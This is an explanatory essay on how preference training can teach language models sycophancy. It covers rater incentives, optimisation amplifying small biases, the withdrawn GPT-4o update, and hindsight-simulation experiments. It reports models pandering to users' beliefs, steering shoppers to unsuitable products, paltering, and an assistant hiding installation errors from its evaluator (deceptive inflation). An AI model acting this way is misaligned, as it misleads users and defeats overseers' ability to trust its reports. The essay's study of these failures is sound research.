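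Pairwise comparisons can increase the pressure to conform. If the rater compares a case for "X" with an equally good case for "not X", both from the same model, the model's track record doesn't help her choose, so she can rely only on her own view. If "X" wins 70 of 100 such comparisons, the Bradley-Terry formula scores it 0.85 points higher than "not X".

### If raters learn that the model always agrees

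So far the rater has believed that the model follows its evidence. If she finds out that it answers "X" every time, she learns nothing from that answer, and her score for it drops from 0.90 to 0.70, the probability she started with. Her score for "not X" depends on how she interprets an answer she has never seen the model give. If she assumes it reflects ordinary evidence, she still gives it 0.63.

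Agreeing therefore still scores higher, though by 0.07 instead of 0.27. Without results, even a fully informed rater who scores answers this way trains the model to agree with her. Her knowledge does make constant agreement less stable. Once ρ passes about 0.21, a model that always agrees would gain by sometimes following its evidence. But as it does so, "X" becomes informative again and its score rises, so the model mixes the two strategies when ρ is between 0.21 and 0.51. At ρ = 0.3, for example, it agrees with the rater against its own evidence about 69% of the time and is right about 73% of the time.

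She might also decide that a model which nearly always agrees would disagree only if it were very sure, and so score "not X" above 0.70. Training would then favor disagreement. Kim and Ryu, in *Yes-Men and No-Men*, describe a similar effect in people, where someone who alone knows how accurate their information is may disobey an instruction in order to look capable. This would not in itself improve a model. Because the rater can't see the evidence, training would reward "not X" whether the evidence for it was weak or strong, until raters noticed that too.

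Most raters probably don't find out, since they read one conversation at a time. The larger gap of 0.27 is therefore more realistic for them.

### What the developer can correct

The developer writes the reward rule, so it could add a bonus for "not X" to offset the raters' lean. But if nobody ever learns the truth, no bonus will make the model's answer depend on the evidence, because the reward depends only on which answer the model gives. With a bonus below 0.27 the model always says "X", and with one above 0.27 it always says "not X". At exactly 0.27, both answers earn the same reward.

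The bonus becomes useful with even a few results. At ρ = 0.05, a bonus of 0.27 means the model does best by answering honestly, saying "X" when its evidence favours X and "not X" when it doesn't. Without the bonus, ρ would have to be ten times higher. But at ρ = 0.05 the bonus can't be off by more than about 0.03. To set it that precisely, the developer would need to know how strongly raters lean towards one answer on each question and how much they trust the model, and it seldom knows either.

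In *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) reply to Prendergast that a firm can use "integrity contracts" to get a worker both to do the work and to report honestly what he found. This supports the view that conformity comes from a poor reward rule rather than being an unavoidable result of subjective evaluation. But any such rule must compare the answer with something that depends on the truth. In Prendergast's model, the boss's own estimate can serve this purpose as long as the worker can't predict it. In preference training, the comparison would have to be with a result, a reliable check, or an opinion that the AI can't guess.

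### How hidden and revealed opinions lead to different behaviour

A model can learn to conform even though a single rater's opinion is hard to guess, because it only needs to have been rewarded, on similar questions, for saying what most raters believe. If raters' errors were independent, they would cancel out and the model would have to be honest. But raters share some errors, and averaging over many raters doesn't remove those.

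Suppose that 60% of raters lean towards X and 40% lean away from it, that each is 70% sure, and that all of them think the model is right 80% of the time. If the prompt doesn't reveal which kind of rater will score the answer, the average scores are:

- "X": 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.63 ≈ 0.79
- "not X": 0.6 × 0.63 + 0.4 × 0.90 ≈ 0.74

The majority's answer wins, and the model gives it to everybody. This is conformity to the common view.

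If the prompt reveals the rater's opinion, the model can score higher by answering "X" to raters who believe X and "not X" to the others. It then scores 0.90 with both groups. This is both pandering and tailoring, and it results from the added information in the prompt, with no change to the reward rule.

Tailoring is also harder to discourage, since the two groups' ratings no longer offset each other. Suppose that people's opinions on this question are unrelated to the truth, and that the model's evidence makes it 80% sure of an answer the majority rejects. With opinions hidden, the model does better by following its evidence once raters learn about 8% of results, but that threshold rises to 31% when the prompt shows that the rater belongs to the majority.

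Users easily reveal their opinions in prompts. Shapira and colleagues distinguish a user who states that climate change is a hoax from one who asks why so-called experts lie about it. The second user implies the same belief just as plainly. A user's opinion can also emerge over several messages.

On Prendergast's account, a boss should hide her opinion until the last possible moment, because announcing it removes the worker's reason to find anything out. Hanson, on Overcoming Bias, finds it odd that bosses with yes-men usually make their views clear anyway. He suggests that they want to show dominance, or that their own superiors judge them by whether their staff agree with them. Chatbot users reveal their views more innocently, because it is hard to ask for help with a plan without showing what one thinks of it.

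This argument assumes that the person whose opinion appears in the prompt is also the rater, or at least thinks like the rater. That is true of users pressing thumbs up or down and of labellers who write their own prompts, but it needn't be true of a labeller reading a stranger's conversation. If she thinks the stranger is wrong, she may mark down an answer that agrees with him, and the guidelines that Wang and colleagues published ask her to flag such answers. Labeller ratings should therefore push a model mainly towards what labellers believe, and user ratings towards what each user believes. A labeller can still train the model to tailor its answers to users' opinions if she scores each answer by how much it would please the user.

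Ratings can also favor common opinions before training begins. Hanson notes that a boss with several workers can pay each of them for agreeing with the others, which gives each worker a reason to guess the common opinion. Dropping the ratings that differ most from the rest, as Wang and colleagues do, also favors common opinion, though less strongly. If a company also judged its raters by how often they agreed with one another, the raters themselves would have a reason to become yes-men.

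### Raters who can check, follow instructions or know the subject

One reply is that raters can look things up instead of relying on their first opinion. If a search settles the question, it has the same effect as seeing the result, and it counts towards ρ in the calculations above. A rater who could settle 51% of claims like X would make it worthwhile for the model to follow its evidence, even if the rater never saw the consequences of the answers. This is a strong reply for plain factual questions.

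Checking helps less when the check is fallible. Suppose the rater checks every answer and her check is right 90% of the time. She starts out 90% sure of "X", so if "X" fails the check, she is still 51% sure of it. A model whose evidence points to "not X" can still expect a rating of about 0.70 for saying "X" and 0.63 for saying "not X". Her check has to be right about 93% of the time before the model can expect a higher rating for the honest answer. Checking only the answers that surprise her doesn't help here, however good the check is, because "X" goes unchecked and still gets 0.90. Reading the model's argument helps only to the extent that false claims are harder to argue convincingly than true ones, and a fluent model can often argue either side.

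Instructions to reward accuracy don't remove the problem, since the rater in the example already follows them perfectly. She ignores tone and flattery and scores each answer by her honest estimate of how likely it is to be right. Such instructions can stop raters from also rewarding agreement for its own sake, a habit that would add to the 0.27. They can also prompt a rater to mark down an answer that accepts a false premise, but only if she knows the premise is false, so she won't tick the box for flagging it if she shares the user's mistake.

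Expertise makes a bigger difference. When a rater's confidence is justified, as in the example, conformity can lower the model's accuracy no further than her own. If an expert is rightly 90% sure of X and the model's evidence is right 80% of the time, the model should defer to her, and learning to agree makes it more accurate.

This protection weakens as models improve. If the model's evidence is right 95% of the time, always agreeing with the same expert lowers accuracy by 5 points. Honesty is then the better strategy only if she learns the truth in at least about 47% of cases, slightly below the 51% for the ordinary rater. Experts in a field also tend to have learned from the same teachers and textbooks, so a model trained on their ratings would conform to the profession's accepted view, including any parts that newer evidence has overturned.

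## How biased ratings become biased behaviour

A slight bias in the ratings can become a strong bias in the model's behaviour. Shapira and colleagues explain that comparisons between answers score agreeing with the user above correcting them, and optimisation then amplifies the difference. Their mathematics shows when agreement will grow, but not how much of a real chatbot's sycophancy comes from this process. Recent evidence suggests that much of it exists before preference training begins.

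### From comparisons to a reward gap

Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise, and adds that they think it does. Some of the model's possible answers endorse this false belief and others correct it. The reward gap is the average score of the answers that endorse it minus that of the answers that correct it.

The score gap between agreeing and correcting answers comes from mixed pairs, where a rater chooses between one of each. A comparison between two agreeing answers only affects how they rank against each other. If raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of mixed pairs, it scores log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, higher under the Bradley-Terry model.

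This treats all agreeing answers as equally good. Suppose instead that one in ten is crude flattery that beats a correction only 1% of the time, while the others still win 60%. Agreeing answers would win 54% of mixed pairs, but their average score would be about 0.1 points below that of the corrections, because Bradley-Terry gives a very low score to answers that almost always lose. Shapira and colleagues prove that a few heavy losses can reverse the gap no matter how large the majority for agreement is, unless it is unanimous.

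### What optimisation does to the gap

In reinforcement learning, developers commonly reward high scores but penalise the model for moving too far from its starting behaviour. The best solution to this trade-off has a simple form:

new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(β × score) / Z

The optimisation strength, β, is higher when the penalty is lighter. Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Real training algorithms only approximate this solution.

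Suppose that 40% of the starting model's answers agree with the false belief, and that all answers within each group have the same score. The odds of agreement are then 40 to 60, or 2/3. With raters preferring agreement 60% of the time, training multiplies these odds by 1.5 to the power β:

- at β = 1, the odds are 2/3 × 1.5 = 1, so 50% of answers agree
- at β = 5, the odds are 2/3 × 1.5⁵ ≈ 5.06, so about 84% agree

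The model ends up agreeing far more often than the raters wanted it to. They chose the agreeing answer six times out of ten, and at β = 5 the model gives it more than eight times out of ten. The starting point matters too:

| Share of starting answers that agree | At β = 1 | At β = 5 | At β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 7% | 37% |
| 40% | 50% | 84% | 97% |
| 80% | 86% | 97% | 99.6% |

A model that almost never endorses the belief is fairly safe under weak optimisation, but strong optimisation can make a rare answer common. These figures aren't forecasts for any real system. β has no natural unit, since doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β.

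The same process can also reduce agreement. If raters prefer the correction 60% of the time, agreement falls from 40% to 31% at β = 1 and to 8% at β = 5.

In the crude flattery example, very weak optimisation slightly reduces agreement because agreeing answers score lower on average. But at β = 5, agreement rises to 82%, as training almost eliminates the crude flattery and multiplies the polished kind, which is harder for a reader to notice. Conversely, if a few corrections score exceptionally well, strong optimisation will favour them even if agreeing answers score higher on average. Agreement grows exactly when agreeing correlates positively with e^(β × score) among the starting model's answers.

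Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to the reward that stops agreement from growing. The developer subtracts a penalty from the reward for agreeing answers whenever the user's belief is false. In the worked case the penalty is 0.41 points, which cancels the gap and leaves agreement at 40%. The penalty doesn't reduce the sycophancy the model started with, and the developer has to know which beliefs are false to apply it. The paper doesn't test this exact correction, but it cites work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

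### Testing the mechanism

Shapira and colleagues measured how often the gap favours agreement, using factual questions from public benchmarks. In some prompts the user tentatively suggested an answer, and in others the user doubted the model's first answer and asked if it was sure. For each prompt, the researchers instructed a model to write 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that put accuracy first, then scored them with public reward models trained on human comparisons. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar across three reward models with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

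Correction therefore scored higher on most prompts, and the 30–40% may be an overestimate. Answers written to support someone probably also sound warmer and more confident, and the researchers didn't control for length or strength of sentiment. Some prompts contained no error to correct. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. In one of the listed templates, the user suggests the right answer. Commercial reward models are often much larger than these three, so their share could differ.

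The next test used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. A larger N means stronger optimisation. On prompts where the reward model had scored agreement higher, sycophancy rose as N grew, and on the other prompts it fell. This result follows partly from the test's design, because the same reward model measured the gap and picked the answers. But a different model wrote the answers this time, without instructions to agree or correct, so the gap wasn't just a product of the original 128 answers. An openly available chatbot trained by reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the checkpoint its developers started from.

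In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) changed how an automated judge scored answers, then trained a model on the scores. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make the judge favour sycophancy. For each value, a language model wrote one rubric that emphasised it and another that suppressed it. The rubric emphasising social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", although the request for a rubric hadn't mentioned sycophancy.

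The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, with each rubric and counted how often each copy failed to challenge a claim that needed challenging. After 1,000 steps, the rate was 39.9% with the emphasised rubrics and 36.9% with the suppressed ones. The difference grew from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500 and 3.0 at the end, as the theory predicts when a model is increasingly optimised for a biased reward. It was still small, even though the researchers had searched for values that would produce it. The rate was 37.9% with a neutral judge, and values picked at random moved it in either direction.

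### What people's ratings reward

The claim that human ratings cause sycophancy owes much to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which found sycophancy in five assistants of the time. One test used 15 famous poems. When a user credited a poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the mistake in their analysis. This is good evidence of pandering, because the researchers had checked that each assistant could attribute the poems correctly.

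To look for a cause, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset and had GPT-4 label how the two answers differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. A statistical model used these labels to predict which answer the rater had preferred, and was right 71.3% of the time. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one, and raters also rewarded truthfulness.

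No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, but optimisation can amplify small effects. If agreement were worth the full six points, the agreeing answer would win 56% of otherwise equal comparisons. By the formula, a model that agreed 40% of the time would then agree 69% of the time at β = 5.

When Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against the reward model behind Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased, perhaps because the reward model also gave higher scores to qualities that conflict with flattery. When they gave the same reward model a dialogue in which the user explicitly asked for the truth, best-of-N selection produced more truthful answers. This suggests the reward model had some ability to recognise the truth, which its earlier scores hadn't fully reflected.

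The study didn't separate justified from unjustified agreement, and a rater who prefers an answer that agrees with a correct user is doing the job well. Bhattacharjee and colleagues made that distinction in three datasets, including the Anthropic collection. In the Anthropic data, raters preferred the more validating answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less validating one in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers from competing models, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a collection from five countries. Much of the preference for validating answers came from cases where the user was right.

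For moral or interpersonal claims that were wrong, the results differed sharply between groups of raters. Chatbot Arena voters favoured validation by 23.4 points and the Anthropic raters by 3.4, while the Community Alignment raters leaned slightly against it, so it is hard to claim a general human preference for flattery. Even when raters favour agreement because the user is right, a reward model could still learn to favour agreement whether or not the user is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train models on these ratings, so they can't tell how often that happens.

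Shapira and colleagues suspect that people who rate answers to their own prompts add more bias than independent labellers. They suggest that a rater may favour an agreeing answer because it feels kinder, which can influence anyone, or because the rater shares the prompt's mistaken belief. The second reason should be strongest when raters wrote the prompt, since the belief is then their own. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. The high figure for Chatbot Arena fits it, but the three datasets also differ in their questions, answers and instructions to raters. A fair test would have both kinds of rater judge the same pairs of answers.

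### What people say they want

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which people mentioned truthfulness most often when asked which values they wanted from AI. They may not give truthfulness the same priority when they rate answers.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares the qualities people say they value in AI answers with those they reward, using a public dataset from late 2023 called PRISM. PRISM's 1,396 participants first scored the importance of several qualities, then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. On average they gave factuality 88.7 out of 100 and fluency 86.8. When they explained why they had chosen particular answers, they scored fluency higher, at 82.6, and factuality at 79.4. Features that the survey hadn't mentioned, including length, formatting and the wording of refusals, were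 at least as strongly associated with ratings as the text measures designed to capture the surveyed qualities.

Participants who cared more about a quality favoured models that other participants perceived as strong in it, so they didn't necessarily misreport their priorities. But they didn't favour answers that scored higher on the corresponding text measure. A rater who sincerely wants facts may reward answers that seem factual, whether or not they are.

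Experiments with deliberately sycophantic chatbots show more directly what users reward. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than the alternatives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose which to continue with, and 54.6% picked the sycophantic one. They were more likely than the others to say their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. A thumbs-up or a vote doesn't record whether a user preferred an answer because it was useful or because it made them feel understood.

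There seems to be a limit to how much flattery people want. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants rated a model with extra sycophancy as less useful and less enjoyable than the baseline. The differences were tiny (0.07 and 0.03 points on the rating scale), and according to the paper, companies may already have adjusted the baseline to users' taste. In the worked case above, an answer either agrees or doesn't, but flattery can also vary in degree. If approval rises with flattery and then falls, optimisation should settle near the amount people like best, which may still make the advice less accurate.

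### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update is the best-known case in which user approval apparently changed a commercial chatbot. OpenAI says the update combined a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial on its own. The company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

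A signal can have this effect without being very strong. In an invented example, a flattering answer scores 0.2 points below a frank one on the primary signal and 0.4 points above it on thumbs ratings. If thumbs ratings make up 10% of the reward, the flattering answer is 0.14 points behind overall. If they make up 40%, it is 0.04 points ahead, and further optimisation favours flattery.

OpenAI's checks before launch didn't stop the update. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. A small share of users tried the new model in A/B tests and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable results and launched because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong.

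The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching the problem. They tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so they mostly measured user approval again. If approval had pushed the model towards flattery in training, a test based on approval would tend to count it as an improvement. The expert testers had much less data, but they judged how the model should behave.

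Within two days of the release, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and it then withdrew the release completely. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

The case shows that a model can please users in a test and still be bad enough to withdraw within days. It doesn't establish how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed, because OpenAI gave only an early assessment and didn't publish a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without them. Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. In later tests on 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate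 agreement by 7 points on average, with no further training. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

### Sycophancy before preference training

If preference training were the main source of sycophancy, models should show much less of it beforehand. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, checked this in three model families whose developers had released a checkpoint after each training stage. They used three tests:

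- SycEval asks mathematical and medical questions and then disputes the answers. The score is the share of challenges that make the model replace a correct answer with a wrong one.
- The opinion test, by Perez and colleagues, describes a person and their views, then asks the model to take a side. A model that ignored the person's views would agree about 50% of the time.
- ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy in personal advice, such as validating the user's feelings or accepting a doubtful premise.

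| Test | Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Change in the preference stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | −5.4 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | +3.3 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | −5.8 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 0 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | +2.2 |
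| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | +7.2 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | −2.4 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | +4.0 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | −0.8 |

In all nine comparisons, the checkpoint before preference training already scored at least 92% as high as the one after it. Preference training raised the score in four of them, by an average of 4.2 points. Including the decreases, the average change was only about 0.3 points. Supervised fine-tuning had a much larger effect on personal advice, adding 27 to 35 points.

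The 92% figure, which comes from Tülu 3's opinion score, makes the preference stage look slightly less important than it was. Preference training raised that score from 84.8% to 92.0%. The score was already 34.8 points above the neutral 50% before this stage, which is 83% of the 42-point excess it had afterwards. The share of answers that went against the user fell by nearly half, from 15.2% to 8.0%.

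The mixed results fit the reweighting formula, which allows optimisation to reduce agreement wherever corrections score higher. Preference training raised two scores and lowered none on opinions, but it lowered two of the three on SycEval, where the questions have right answers. This could be because raters or judges who can check an answer have less reason to reward conformity, but nine comparisons are too few to be sure.

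Yang and colleagues also found a direction in each model's internal activity that distinguished agreeing from disagreeing answers, and measured how strongly the training data activated it. In two of the three model families, supervised fine-tuning data and preference data activated it about equally on average, but the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. The measure may partly reflect tone, since the highest-scoring datasets contained many words such as "glad" and "fun", and the researchers accept that it can't prove what caused the behaviour. Within the preference data, the chosen answers scored higher on average than the rejected ones in all three families, so the pairs favoured the sycophantic direction. However, training on them often left the test scores unchanged or lower.

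It is unclear how far the results apply to chatbots like GPT-4o. The three models are small (3 to 8 billion parameters), and their developers used DPO or a related method on fixed pairs of answers, not reinforcement learning. The pairs also may not represent human taste, given the gaps in public documentation that Lambert describes. As a preliminary check, Yang and colleagues scored a separate public collection of human preferences, which activated the sycophantic direction less than either the fine-tuning or the preference data did.

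Preference training may also have influenced the earlier stages. Frontier models that had been through preference training wrote a sizable portion of the supervised fine-tuning data. A small model that copies their answers could inherit sycophancy from another company's raters before its own developer collects any ratings. Yang and colleagues can't trace this influence because the companies don't disclose how they train their models. It is unlikely to explain all of the sycophancy, since the base models already sided with the user on about 72% of the opinion questions.

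None of the three families learned from live users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of answers to their own questions. If the conjecture about prompt authors is right, those ratings should produce the most bias. To measure the effect, a developer could train two copies of the same checkpoint, one on users' ratings and one on independent labellers' ratings of the same answers, and compare how often each copy abandons a correct answer.

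## Experiments that change what the evaluator knows

If raters reward pleasing answers because they can't see the consequences, showing them the consequences should change what a model learns. The cleanest test keeps the training method fixed and changes only what the evaluator knows. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran such a test with shopping advice, where the chatbot has access to facts the customer doesn't have.

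### Rating after a simulated purchase

Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, delays the rating until the customer has bought something and seen how it turned out:

1. The chatbot receives a table of three products, such as televisions, with a price and eight features for each. The table leaves some features unspecified.
2. A simulated shopper, played by a language model, has one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution. It can't see the features, so it has to ask the chatbot.
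3. The shopper picks one of the products or buys nothing.
4. A language model acting as a "world model" simulates the result, for example that the television turns out not to have 8K resolution.
5. The evaluator compares the service at two shops and says which was better. These choices train the chatbot.

Ordinary training skips step 4. Both kinds of evaluator read the whole conversation, but only the one in this method learns how the purchase turned out. This raises ρ from 0 to 1, although the results are simulated.

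Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 training comparisons for each of three tasks: shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing an online course. Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B served as the chatbots, and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B served as both the evaluator and the world model. The researchers trained the chatbots with DPO and with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

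Each purchase received a score called its "true utility". Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so the best possible purchase scored 1.

After ordinary PPO training, Llama 2's average satisfaction rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. Since no purchase can have a utility below −1, at least 71% of the simulated shoppers must have bought something that failed their one requirement. After training with hindsight, the average rating was lower, at 0.41, but true utility was higher, at 0.18. The pattern was similar for DPO, where true utility was −0.51 after ordinary training and 0.18 with hindsight.

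In one conversation, a shopper wanted the cheapest television that could play 3D films. The table listed 3D for the two more expensive sets but didn't specify it for the cheapest, at $953. The ordinary model answered that all three could play 3D films, and the shopper bought the cheapest. The hindsight-trained model explained that the table didn't specify whether the cheapest set could play them, and recommended the cheaper of the other two, at $1,475.

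### Why an inaccurate simulator can still help

A simulated result can be wrong, but its errors don't depend on the conversation, provided that the developer keeps the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. That is a reason to trust it over a rater's judgement, which the chatbot's answers can sway. If the rater reads in an answer that a television has 8K resolution, she expects 8K and rates the advice accordingly, so training can favour the claim whether or not it's true.

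Suppose the simulator is wrong about the resolution 30% of the time, at random. A chatbot that steers shoppers to a set with 8K gets a good simulated result in 70% of cases, and one that lies and sells them a set without 8K gets a good result in 30%. The honest chatbot still gets good results 40 percentage points more often. The errors shrink the difference, so training needs more examples, but the difference disappears only when the simulator is wrong half the time.

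Liang and colleagues tested this by replacing the 70-billion-parameter world model with Llama 2 7B, the same model they were training as the chatbot. The smaller model simulated results less accurately, but true utility after PPO training was still 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the large world model and −0.71 for ordinary training.

Systematic errors are harder to deal with than random ones. If the simulator wrongly treats every expensive television as having 8K, training rewards the chatbot for steering shoppers towards expensive televisions, though not for misdescribing them. The same applies to anything else the simulator overrates. More training data won't average out these errors, just as it won't average out the errors that raters share.

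### The study with people

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two versions of Llama 3 8B, trained with DPO on either immediate or hindsight feedback. Each participant received a requirement, could ask the chatbot about the feature and the price, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

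| | Ordinary training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Later rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

A company that compared these models by immediate ratings would have found almost no difference and slightly preferred the one that misled its customers. The immediate ratings were somewhat informative for the hindsight-trained model, since people who rated it highly tended to have made better purchases. Liang and colleagues found no significant relationship of this kind for the ordinary model.

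The differences are large, but they come from only ten shopping scenarios. The 200 participants read replies that the models had written beforehand, so the study compares ten samples of each model's behaviour, each read by ten people. The statistical tests appear to treat every participant as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are, although the hindsight-trained model did consistently better across the scenarios. Participants also didn't spend their own money or have to use the television afterwards.

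The training comparisons also came from a language model simulating the evaluator, not from people. To check its judgments, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten training scenarios, and the majority preferred the same shop as the model every time. This agreement is reassuring for shopping, where most people agree that a television without the required feature is a bad purchase. It is weaker evidence for topics on which people disagree about what counts as a good result.

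The ordinary evaluator in this experiment also has less information than many real raters, because it can't look anything up and they often have a search engine. A third group of evaluators, given the product table but not the result of the purchase, would have shown how much of the improvement comes from seeing consequences and how much from knowing the facts.

No one seems to have independently replicated the hindsight training yet, but *Machine Bullshit* (2025) uses the same marketplace and utility measure to compare how much different kinds of misleading talk hurt customers. After preference training, the most harmful kind was paltering, which means misleading someone with true but selective statements. Its harm to customers nearly doubled, overtaking that of unverified claims, while vague "weasel words" became less misleading. A rater who checks each sentence against the facts would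 miss much of the paltering, because each sentence is true, but one who sees the disappointing purchase is more likely to notice that something was missing.

### When evaluators see only part of what happened

An evaluator may also not know what the AI did. When a chatbot browses the web, for example, the user sees the answer but not the pages behind it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this case mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They predict two distortions when training rewards behaviour for how good it looks to someone with incomplete information.

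In one example, an assistant has installed a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and can go on to install CUDA, software for running calculations on the graphics chip. Success earns another 10 points and failure loses 5. The evaluator reads only a log. The assistant can suppress error messages, but hiding a failure this way brings a further penalty because users dislike it. A log with no mention of CUDA could therefore mean that the assistant sensibly stopped after the driver, or tried, failed and hid the failure.

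Lang and colleagues do not set values for the probabilities or the penalty. The table below uses their formulas with a 30% chance of success and a penalty of 1. The trusting evaluator thinks a silent log hides a failure 20% of the time, and the suspicious one thinks 90%.

| What the assistant does after the driver | Real value | Value to a trusting evaluator | Value to a suspicious evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
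| Stops | **1.0** | −0.2 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 0.5 | 0.5 | **0.5** |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | −0.2 | **3.2** | 0.2 |

Stopping is the best choice, but neither evaluator rewards it most. The trusting evaluator rates a hidden failure at −0.2 and a visible one at −4, which teaches the assistant to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, in which the assistant makes its work look better by causing the evaluator to overestimate it.

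The suspicious evaluator teaches the assistant to attempt an installation it should have skipped, because the evaluator takes a silent log as a sign of a cover-up. This is overjustification, in which the assistant gives up real value to avoid being underestimated. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. A chatbot might similarly bury a simple answer under sources the user didn't need.

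They prove that if the same events always produce the same log, and the behaviour that looks best isn't the best behaviour, then the behaviour that looks best must involve at least one of these distortions. The result covers DPO as well as reinforcement learning with a reward model. More suspicion isn't a general cure. With these numbers, hiding errors remains advantageous unless the evaluator is more than 83% sure that silence hides a failure, and that much suspicion creates the other problem.

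In small simulations, Lang and colleagues also gave the learning algorithm information about what the evaluator believed after seeing each log. Ordinary training had failed in all four test cases, but adding this information led to the best behaviour in three. They attributed one of these successes to luck, because the ratings in that case were compatible with several different sets of goals. In practice, a developer would have to know what each evaluator believes, which is about as hard as setting the bonus discussed earlier.

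Hindsight can leave a similar gap. In one failure case from Liang and colleagues, a shopper wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The table listed adjustable racks for a $950 machine and a $770 one, but the hindsight-trained chatbot said only the $950 machine had them, and the shopper bought it. The utility formula gives that purchase a decent score of 770/950, or 0.81, even though the chatbot's claim was false. The evaluator learned that the purchased machine met the requirement but didn't learn that the cheaper one did too.

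Liang and colleagues also tested "oracle" hindsight, which gives the evaluator complete information. People have nothing like this in real life. Alice can find out whether she enjoyed Lisbon, but not whether she would have preferred the city the chatbot left out.

### Results that arrive too early

Some early results of an action are misleading because the important consequences come later. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), automated judges scored 2,849 actions in household tasks. They first saw only what had led up to each action, then its immediate effect as well, and then gradually more of what followed. Showing them the immediate effect moved actions by an average of about two places in their rankings.

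In one task, the agent had to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet, but it put the mug away before heating it. When the judge saw the immediate effects of the agent's actions, its score for this premature step rose to 0.90, while the necessary step of opening the microwave scored only 0.18. The score for opening the microwave rose to 0.66 when the judge could see that the agent went on to heat the mug, and to 0.76 when it had the complete record. Putting the mug in the cabinet looked like progress, and only the later steps showed why the agent had opened the microwave. The experiment did not train a model on these scores, and it involved no one whose opinions the agent could flatter.

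How long an evaluator should wait depends on how quickly later events stop mattering. Liang and colleagues prove that if she judges after *N* steps, her estimate of the difference between two policies can be off by at most

γ^(*N*+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of each step relative to the one before. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.9, the possible error falls from 9 points with no hindsight to about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.1 after 43. If γ is 0.99, 43 steps only bring it down from 99 to 64. Waiting a week may be enough to judge advice about a television, but it reveals very little about advice on a pension.

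### Approval without correctness

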